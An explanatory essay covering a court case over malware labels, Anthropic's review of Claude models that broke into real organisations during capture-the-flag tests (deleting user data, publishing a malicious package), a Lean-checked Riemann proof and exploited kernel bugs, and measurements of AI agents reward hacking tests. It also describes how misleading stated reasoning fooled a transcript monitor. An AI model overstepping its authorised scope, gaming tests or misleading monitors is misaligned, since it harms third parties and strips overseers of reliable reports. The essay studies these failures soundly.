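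They compared the labels with an earlier case about a guide to nutritional supplements. The guide's star ratings were opinions, even though they were based on scientific criteria, because the publisher had to choose which criteria to use. But the publisher also awarded a medal to any manufacturer that met two conditions, one on manufacturing practice and one on laboratory certification of its labels. Withholding the medal from a manufacturer that met both falsely implied that it had not. The two conditions amounted to a specification, and anyone with the records could check the award against them.

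Judge Patrick Bumatay, who dissented, thought "malicious" was a subjective label. He argued that a yes-or-no question does not always have an objective answer, since one can also ask whether green is the best colour. A government glossary that Enigma cited for the meaning of "threat" contained at least 20 definitions. His best example was adware, which monitors what people do online to choose advertisements. It often pays for free software, and users have typically agreed to it in the terms and conditions without noticing. Two people could accept all of those facts and still disagree about whether the purpose was "nefarious", the word the majority used.

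The two sides are partly answering different questions. A claim can be factual even if nobody can check it from the code. The majority's definition depends on intent and authorisation, which lawyers try to prove with emails, contracts and witnesses, so a program given only SpyHunter's code could not apply it. The definition works well for ransomware, which no victim agreed to. It is much harder to apply to adware, because even a perfect record of what the user clicked would not settle whether the user consented.

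At that stage the judges had to assume that Enigma's allegations were true. They ruled only that Enigma could try to prove the labels false, and did not decide whether its products were malware. Tushnet (2023), in *The fact/opinion divide*, adds that courts generally seem more willing to treat a company's claim as provable when it criticises a rival than when it praises itself. The line between fact and opinion therefore depends partly on who is speaking, which analysing the software cannot reveal.

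### The case since 2023

In *The 9th Circuit Keeps Trying to Ruin Cybersecurity*, the law professor Eric Goldman expected the trial court to dismiss the case a third time. Malwarebytes argued that its labels were part of a working product, not advertisements, and that it had explained its terms to users. But in June 2024 that court, the Northern District of California, ruled that Enigma had alleged enough to continue. The labels appeared in a free version of the product, near a button marked "Upgrade Now". Enigma also said it had received hundreds of complaints, including some from customers who asked why Malwarebytes was detecting its programs as malware. The court let three of the four original claims proceed, still without deciding whether the labels were false.

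Tushnet (2024), in *Is a free trial version "commercial speech"?*, considered the advertising question an edge case. Goldman, in *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law*, was much more critical, arguing that under the court's logic the same label could be an advertisement in the free version but not in the paid one. He expected that most security companies would never again label another security company's product as malicious, even when the label would be correct and help consumers.

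That prediction is probably too strong, but the incentive exists. It could also distort malware datasets that take their labels from security companies' verdicts.

### Four intrusions during security tests

In the Enigma case, everyone at least agreed whose computers the software was running on. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models confused real organisations' systems with practice targets, or said they did. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information. Breaking in was the assigned task, so the intrusions were unauthorised only because of whose systems the models attacked.

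Irregular, an outside testing company, built the environments in the three incidents that Anthropic first reported in July, and Anthropic later said that Irregular was also responsible for the fourth. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. None of the prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then got into a security company's live database. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to inspect them. PyPI removed the package within an hour.
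- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, and in the most aggressive one it downloaded and deleted user data.
- An internal research model broke into the systems of unrelated organisations after its own target shut down. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up. The command for ending the task did not work. It tried seven more times, and in the course of the run it also broke into an outside organisation's machine.

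The logs are fairly strong evidence of these actions, although finding the right logs was not easy. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, relied on AI agents and missed the fourth incident. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

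### How the models weighed the evidence

It was much harder to establish why the models did it. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that the internet was simulated. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* notes that this contradicts the July explanation.

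Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to *biased reasoning*, meaning the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. To test this, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 every result the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1%, treated 72% as part of the simulation, and ignored the question for the rest. Mythos 5 could evidently recognise the evidence, but rarely did so during the task.

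The internal research model showed a weaker form of the same bias. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and labelled 31% of its evidence as real, while a copy that saw each piece separately labelled 66% as real. Some of the evidence did suggest it wasn't. For example, a well-known public resource was missing, and some replies arrived implausibly fast. The model's conclusion was wrong, but this part of its reasoning was more careful than anything Mythos 5 did.

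Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that it had permission to access the system. When researchers paused the transcript and questioned the model, it said in 89% of its answers that the company was real and in 75% that it was authorised to access the system. When they asked who had granted the authorisation, it conceded every time that nobody had.

The researchers also replayed parts of this transcript after adding one piece of information. The table gives the share of replays in which Opus 4.7 took each kind of action against the real company. The percentages are consistent with 48 replays in each row, so small differences mean little.

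| Information added | Only read data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 31% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 21% | 2% | 77% |
| An instruction from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Evidence about permission made a large difference, but more evidence that the company was real made almost none, because the model was already treating it as real. This helps testers, who can state permissions clearly, but the model's outputs had almost never raised the question of permission unprompted.

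### Recklessness and concealment

Anthropic also concluded that the models were reckless, meaning willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. When researchers added signs at one decision point that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at around 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live stopped it from using its original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

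The evidence against the internal research model is more mixed. It did stop on its own, but when researchers replayed that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. In another experiment, when they told the model it could end a broken task without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 had also tried to quit. Some of what looks like recklessness may therefore come from an exercise that gave the models no way to quit.

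Anthropic found that the models never tried to hide what they had done, coordinate with other agents or pursue goals beyond the exercise. It is less clear whether Mythos 5's stated reasoning was sincere. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. A tool that translates a model's internal activity into words also produced signs of "this is real" at 44 of the 234 actions where the model wrote that its environment was simulated. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can invent explanations. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew it was misleading anyone.

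The stated reasoning mattered because it misled another AI. Anthropic tested a monitor, a model that reads transcripts and flags dangerous behaviour, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not. Similarly, the attacker behind the XZ backdoor supplied the explanation for the suspicious errors. But hiding the reasoning would not always help, since the same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had written about the harm it caused.

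Another of Anthropic's safeguards, which blocks dangerous actions by coding agents, would have stopped 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. Anthropic thinks the last figure may be so low because the safeguard's instructions permit legitimate security exercises, and the transcript looked like one.

### How much of the blame belongs to the models

Some outside commentators saw less reason to discuss the models' motives. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, the security company Sophos's response to the July report, McKerchar drew the same lesson he had drawn from an earlier incident at OpenAI, which he had called more a story about containment than about an attacker. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, also about the July report, quotes an analyst who mocked the disclosure as a boast. It also says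 the intrusions would not have happened without prompting.

Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but poor isolation does not explain why models behaved so differently under similar conditions. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which are both newer. The exact rates should be read with caution, partly because models that said the simulation was fake were correct. Models also differ in a related way, in how often they try to escape test environments. Anthropic suspects this difference comes mainly from reward hacking, in which a model learns to pass a test without doing the intended task.

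The assessment has other weaknesses. Anthropic was judging its own products, and it relied heavily on AI models to classify the answers. It has given METR, the evaluation nonprofit, access to the transcripts and its staff for an independent investigation.

### What a written permission can settle

A rule such as "no connection to any address outside this list" is machine-checkable once somebody has written the list. A firewall can enforce it whether or not the model treats the internet as real. It would also have worked when Opus 4.7 confused two companies with nearly the same name, because their addresses differ. In these tests, the restriction existed only as a sentence in a prompt. Before each run, a short program could have tried to reach an outside address and cancelled the exercise if the connection succeeded.

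Enforcing a rule about which systems are in scope is more dependable than reminding a model of it. When researchers told Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier.

The list helps less when a task requires broad access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers had deliberately given it internet access. A rule about connections could not have separated those actions from the permitted ones, so the testers would have needed more detailed rules for what the model could do at each address.

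Permission also has to come from someone entitled to give it. Opus 4.7 often guessed that the real company had made an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise. If a tester had put that company's address on the list by mistake, a checker would have correctly enforced the list and let the attack through. The only remedy is for a person to confirm the arrangement with the company.

In the Enigma dispute, two permissions conflicted. A customer who installed both products had agreed to let Malwarebytes remove threats and to let Enigma's SpyHunter run. Malwarebytes's users could exclude a program from its scans, but Enigma said the default settings effectively prevented this. A program can check that such a setting exists, but a person has to judge whether an ordinary customer could be expected to find it.

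An overseer who only wants to block an action does not need to know the intent behind it. Intent matters for deciding who is liable and for predicting what a model will do where no rule applies. To investigate intent, Anthropic's researchers could return the model to the moment of decision, change one fact and watch what it did, which no court can do with a human defendant. They still found that the model's explanation of its actions changed with the wording of the question.

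## The Riemann hypothesis in Lean: what the machine checked and what people checked

A formal proof should be the best case for machine checking, because whether a theorem is true doesn't depend on anyone's permission or intent. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean and no readable paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct, although nobody had read the 17 million lines.

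### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic, so a program can check it. People used to write such proofs by hand. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

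Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013, while at Microsoft. Its *proof kernel* is the small part that checks every step of a proof. A proof that 3 is odd, for example, must supply a whole number *k* and show that 3 = 2*k* + 1. The proof works with *k* = 1, but with *k* = 2, an example de Moura uses in a talk, the equation becomes 3 = 5 and Lean rejects the proof. An AI can search for a proof by any method, however unreliable, because the kernel checks the result. Proof-carrying code divides the work in the same way.

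Every proof starts from *axioms*, which are statements accepted without proof. Lean has three standard ones. Roughly, they are that two statements are equal if each implies the other, that one can choose an element from any non-empty collection, and that when objects are grouped by some relation, related objects are in the same group. According to the Lean community's guide *Did you prove it?*, users can also add their own axioms, including false ones, or skip a step by writing "sorry". Both appear when a user has Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on.

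Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines. More than 700 people have contributed to it. Alpöge's proof builds directly on Mathlib alone and is about seven times its length.

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

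- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement?
- Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Programs can do most of the work on the last three, but people have to decide whether the statement is right.

### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no three positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. The Xena post gives a short Lean version: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3 then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. This version compiles and looks right, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero. Setting *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 and *n* = 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0.

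That mistake would not mislead anyone for long, because a working kernel cannot accept a proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose the author means to require *a*, *b* and *c* to be greater than zero, but types "less than" by accident. No natural number is less than zero, so the statement now covers no cases. It is trivially true, and a very short proof of it would pass every check.

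Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis. It uses the zeta function, which for a complex number *s* with real part above 1 is

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to every other complex number except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and these are called the trivial zeros. The hypothesis is about all the others. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's statement is:

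for every complex *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* ≠ −2(*n* + 1) for every natural number *n*, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is ½.

The statement is right because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so −2(*n* + 1) gives −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are exactly the trivial zeros. If *n* started at 1, the list would begin at −4, and −2 would be a counterexample. The condition *s* ≠ 1 is needed because a function in Lean must return a value for every input, even where the zeta function is undefined.

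A number theorist can check these few lines in minutes, but they use formal definitions of "complex number" and "zeta function", which depend on further definitions. The file that states the hypothesis and four related theorems comes to 51,692 declarations, including definitions and theorems (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Mathematicians trust these definitions because experts in Lean and number theory have vetted Mathlib's statement, and because many other proofs use the same definitions, so a mistake would probably have caused trouble in those proofs. The people who wrote the statement also had no proof of their own to defend, and Alpöge and Claude had to meet the specification those people had set.

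### Statements that are thousands of lines long

Few new theorems have such a convenient specification. Axiom, an AI company, recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Mathlib doesn't define most of the exceptional groups on the list, so Axiom's statement of the theorem relies on an AI-written library. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of that library, and about 5,600 of them contain the crucial definitions. Buzzard wrote that he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups.

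He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes. If a wrong definition had left one of the exceptional groups off the list, the statement would be false and the kernel should have rejected any proof. But if a definition let in groups that don't belong, the theorem would be weaker than the real one and still provable. Only someone who reads the definitions can rule that out.

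The Xena post also mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, which needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The conjecture is still open, so no proof supports the definitions in those lines.

Sometimes the Lean code does not state the main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them (13%) the code neither states nor proves the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard suspects it published before some of the formal proofs were finished. Still, a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that Lean had checked the main theorem.

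Even when the statements match, the written proof and the Lean proof may be different arguments. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. An AI that translates a written proof into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, so it may repair or replace a faulty step. The theorem is then correct, but the check provides little evidence that the written argument is. The paper also proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like Cohen's theorem about viruses, this result is about the general case, and it does not show how often translation goes wrong in practice. The problem did not arise for the Riemann hypothesis, because there was no written proof for the Lean proof to differ from.

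### Compiling the code and comparing the theorem

When Lean compiles a project, it turns the source into the detailed proofs that the kernel checks, which can take a powerful machine. Anthropic had earlier asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his own machine quickly ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. He told the company that he could not vouch for the proof until he saw it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there.

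Alpöge's proof consists of 175,187 modules, or separate files. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, reported that all of them compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. By the next day, dozens of other people had compiled the proof and got the same exported proof file, so a faulty computer or a mistaken report is very unlikely to explain the result.

When Lean code compiles, a person still has to check which theorem it proves. *Did you prove it?* warns that somebody can define a complicated statement, call it "TheRiemannHypothesis", and prove something quite different from the hypothesis. Lean's notation is also flexible enough that a theorem can look like a famous one while its symbols mean something else. A reader has little chance of noticing either problem in millions of lines of code.

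A tool called comparator deals with this problem. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that somebody first writes a *challenge file* in a trusted environment. The file contains the statement to be proved, with "sorry" in place of the proof. Comparator then checks that the submitted theorem's statement and every definition it uses are identical to those in the challenge file. It also checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms and that each chosen kernel accepts it.

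For the Riemann hypothesis, the community wrote a challenge file that imported only Mathlib. Comparator and a second, independent tool confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement. Sutherland found that all 8,322 Mathlib files used in the proof were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies. A person who has read the statement in Mathlib can therefore be confident about what the 17 million lines prove without reading them.

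### Is the proof valid?

Sutherland's list of axioms contained only the three standard ones, so the proof has no gaps and no added assumptions. He also ran several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. The table gives their results as of 22:05 UTC on 20 November.

| Checker | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | All 175,187 modules | Accepted |
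| nanoda | The full exported proof | Accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, latest version | The full exported proof | Accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | All 175,187 modules | Accepted, after a higher step limit for five of them |
| con-leche and con-ron, versions shipped with Lean 4.36.0 | The full exported proof | Declined |
| Lean's official kernel | The full exported proof | Still running |

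The older versions of con-leche and con-ron declined the proof because it contained a kind of definition they did not support, not because they had found an error. A sound checker can decline a correct proof, and here that did little harm because the latest con-leche could handle the definition. By the time of the certification, con-ron had also accepted the proof.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check at the University of Waterloo had the same outcome. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, that proves the same five theorems. Rubinstein ran comparator on it with six kernels, and all six accepted it after five hours.

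Both Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so Claude helped to test a proof it had helped to find. That would be a reason for caution if their reports were the only evidence, but others can repeat the check without relying on Claude, because Sutherland published the exported proof, digital fingerprints of the files and the commands to run. The fastest check takes less than four minutes on a large machine.

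### A false proof that two checkers accepted

The kernel is software too, and in July 2026 it accepted a false proof. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's proof had no visible gaps, but it exploited a bug in the kernel.

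de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, describes what followed. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", from which any statement at all follows, and reported the bug. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour. The mistake was in the kernel's code and not in Lean's underlying logic.

The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that should have caught the error. It exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda that the developer had already fixed in the current version. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) adds that the kernel bug could be exploited even through comparator. Multiplying two checkers' error rates underestimates the risk that both accept a false proof when somebody searches for a bug in each and builds a single proof to exploit both. If each checker wrongly accepted one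 false proof in a thousand, independently and at random, both would accept only about one in a million.

AI has made such searches much easier. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), from six days earlier, reports that Patrick Hulin found another kernel bug, which did not affect comparator, with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then found several more using an AI specialised in cybersecurity. The developers fixed all of them.

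Lawrence Paulson, who created another proof assistant, Isabelle, thinks Lean's design makes such bugs more likely. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argues that Lean puts too much into its kernel, and that storing complete proofs for other programs to check uses a lot of memory for little benefit. He says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a main kernel had missed. He also acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs.

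De Moura's account, published two days later, partly answers this, because nanoda caught every bug that Selsam found. A second checker can therefore block false proofs that the official kernel would accept. But the bugs came from a deliberate search, so they do not show that a second checker has ever kept mathematicians from believing a false theorem.

### Checkers with proofs of their own

After the July bugs, Lean's developers encouraged people to write more checkers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) counts 36 checkers in a public collection. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had asked it to, but he thought the lasting remedy was a checker that had itself been proved correct.

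Claude wrote such a checker, con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision, and also wrote the accompanying proof. Roughly, the proof shows that con-leche cannot accept a false theorem unless set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, contains a contradiction. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel proved that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary mathematics cannot prove its own consistency.

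The guarantee covers the checking algorithm. De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean's compiler, the software that turns con-leche into a working program, could still have a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to appear in Rust's compiler as well.

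This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct, and a bug in that kernel could have let a false proof through. But for the Riemann hypothesis to be wrongly certified, con-leche would also need an actual fault, and the 17 million lines would have to exploit that fault as well as faults in nanoda, lean4lean and the official kernel. That is possible in principle, but much less plausible than a correct proof.

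It also matters little that Claude wrote the checker. A person who distrusts Claude can check the proof about con-leche with other programs, and then needs to read only the statement it proves. The Lean manual lists the assumptions that remain after all these checks. Lean's logic must be sound, comparator and its sandbox must work, the checkers must not all be affected by the same bug, and the person who wrote the challenge file must have written the statement correctly.

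### Treating the proof as data

The Lean Language Reference calls a proof malicious if it is designed to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system. By default, it treats all unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious. This precaution spares the person checking from having to work out what the AI intended.

The precaution is necessary because Lean code can run other programs while it compiles. A hostile library could take over the machine, and then no check run on that machine could be trusted. For this reason, Buzzard compiled the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, an isolated environment.

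For the Riemann hypothesis, the checkers worked on an export of the proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes that lists every definition and step and contains no instructions to run. Even if malicious code had altered the export during the build, the export would still have had to contain a valid proof of the statement in the challenge file to pass. People who want to rely on the theorem can download the export without using the source code.

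So nobody had to decide whether the 17 million lines were malicious. The certification does not show that they are safe to run, and anyone who compiles them still needs a sandbox. Rubinstein ran comparator on the shorter version without a sandbox because his university's computers do not allow one, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result.

A payroll tool cannot be handled this way, because it has to run before it can pay anyone. A theorem is useful once somebody has checked its proof, even if nobody ever runs the code.

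### Certified before anyone could explain it

Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that on the same day the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same result by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had already spent months on the draft. Within hours, readers who had used AI models to examine it wrote to Vakil to report problems, and he added a note saying so. A day of computing settled whether the Lean proof was correct, even though no one could have read it in a lifetime, but months of expert reading had not settled this for Masullo's draft.

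On 21 November, nobody had an explanation of why the proof works. Torres notes that, according to Alpöge, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. A proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow, which has both a readable paper and a Lean version, ranked first, and the Riemann proof ranked last.

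People can use some consequences of a proof without understanding it, provided the proof is correct. Number theorists have proved many results by assuming a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's proof covers that form for a large family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, so results that assumed it only for those functions are now unconditional.

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton have argued since 1979 that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which people read, criticise and absorb its proof. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), which came out days before the Riemann proof, they apply this argument to OpenAI's 722 papers. They call the release of those papers "industrial pollution" and warn that unreadable proofs will use up the limited attention of the people who have to make sense of them.

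The Riemann case is hard to reconcile with the part of this argument about belief. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in a proof that none of them had read. People still argued and cooperated before accepting it, but they were discussing the statement, the tools and the checks. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects that believing a result because Lean accepts it is basically an appeal to authority. That is fair, but most people who use a theorem have not studied its proof either, and they usually can't repeat the referee's check.

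The complaint about attention is stronger. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven experts in formal proof (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) are optimistic about AI but doubt that Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem have much lasting value. Nobody seriously doubted the theorem, so a formal proof is worth having mainly if people can learn from it or build on it. The experts also describe a team that was formalising a result about sphere packing when an AI company produced its own version. The team found it easier to discard the AI's code and start again than to clean it up.

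Grant Sanderson, who makes educational videos about mathematics, writes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that proofs used to be a good sign of understanding, but lose that value when a machine can produce them without understanding. He proposes giving academic credit for a "motivated explanation", much as mathematicians have given it for new proofs. Judging such an explanation would be a fuzzy task, because experts can disagree about whether an argument is well motivated even when they agree that it is correct.

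Work on an explanation began at once. By 22 November, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide to the proof for the original Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. Readers can follow the guide's outline, but they must still rely on the Lean code for the main inequality.

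## AI-written software: what tests and formal specifications miss

Few programs come with a proof that they do what their users want. Developers mostly rely on tests, and AI agents now write more code than developers can read, so passing tests are the only check on much of that code. A formal proof is much stronger evidence, but only about the properties that somebody specified.

### A sorting function with a gap in its specification

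A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose an AI system writes a function that sorts numbers, and a tester gives it [3, 1, 2] and expects [1, 2, 3]. If the test passes, the function works on that list. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁶ possible lists of ten 32-bit numbers, so nobody can test them all.

Testers can still sample inputs at random. If a function fails on a share *q* of inputs, its chance of passing *n* random tests is (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*. A function that fails on one input in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests. If its author tied the failure to one particular list, random tests will almost certainly miss it.

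A proof covers every input that the specification names. Write *x* for the list that goes in and *y* for the list that comes out. A hurried specification might demand only that the output is in order:

for every list *x*, *yᵢ* ≤ *yᵢ*₊₁ for each pair of neighbours in *y*.

A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because an empty list has no elements out of order. A sound checker would correctly accept the proof, but the single test on [3, 1, 2] would have exposed the faulty function. It therefore makes sense to run a few tests even on a program that comes with a proof.

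The author might then add that *x* and *y* must contain the same elements. If that means only that the same values appear in both, the function may turn [2, 2, 1] into [1, 2]. The full condition is that each value appears equally often:

for every value *v*, count(*v*, *y*) = count(*v*, *x*).

For plain numbers, the two conditions together allow exactly one output for each input. But if the company sorts employee records by surname, they don't determine which of two Smiths comes first. They also allow a function that tries every possible order until it finds the right one, even though 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. And they don't rule out a function that sends a copy of the list to another machine.

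### How often AI agents pass tests without doing the task

An AI agent that works until its tests pass has an incentive to exploit any gap in them. Researchers have measured this kind of reward hacking in several ways.

The evaluation nonprofit METR reviewed AI agents' apparently successful runs on long tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, states that the agent had cheated in at least 16% of these runs on tasks that take people over eight hours. The figure is a minimum because reviewers can only count the cheating they notice. METR also found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify. Most of the successes on long tasks may therefore well be real.

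Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, looked at what happens as programs get larger. They gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a parser for a common data format to an operating-system kernel. The reference solutions ran from about 1,500 to 110,000 lines. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked features one at a time, and could run it as often as their budget allowed. A hidden set checked the same features in combination. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group records, while a hidden test did both in a single query. The specification already required these combinations, so a correct program would pass both sets. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

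Δ = *s*(visible) − *s*(hidden).

One database passed all its visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 percentage points.

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely, and weaker models did worse. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden scores, which only one run in ten exceeded, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Length alone predicts the gap poorly (R² = 0.21), because some short programs have parts that interact in difficult ways and some long programs divide easily into separate parts.

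Zhao and colleagues call this difference the "reward hacking gap", which is a misleading name for most of what they found. They inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent had built each feature separately and the features did not work together, a mistake that a human programmer in a hurry could also make. In the database, for example, the code that grouped records could not find the columns that the code for joining tables had added.

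Combinations are also harder to get right. When the researchers added tests of combinations to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database, rose by 25 points for a C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. If the agents had mainly been exploiting weak tests, better tests should have narrowed the gap more consistently.

In one case, an agent wrote a clearly fake C compiler that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, it had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that chose between versions used only the visible scores, so it kept the fake and dropped the real one. An overseer who ranks work by visible test results can make the same mistake.

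The agents in this study used models such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. More capable models had smaller gaps, so current models would probably do better on the same 30 tasks. People also give current models larger tasks.

The most recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes crossing a boundary the agent should have respected, as well as fooling the scoring system (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to a Ukrainian news report on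 the launch, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

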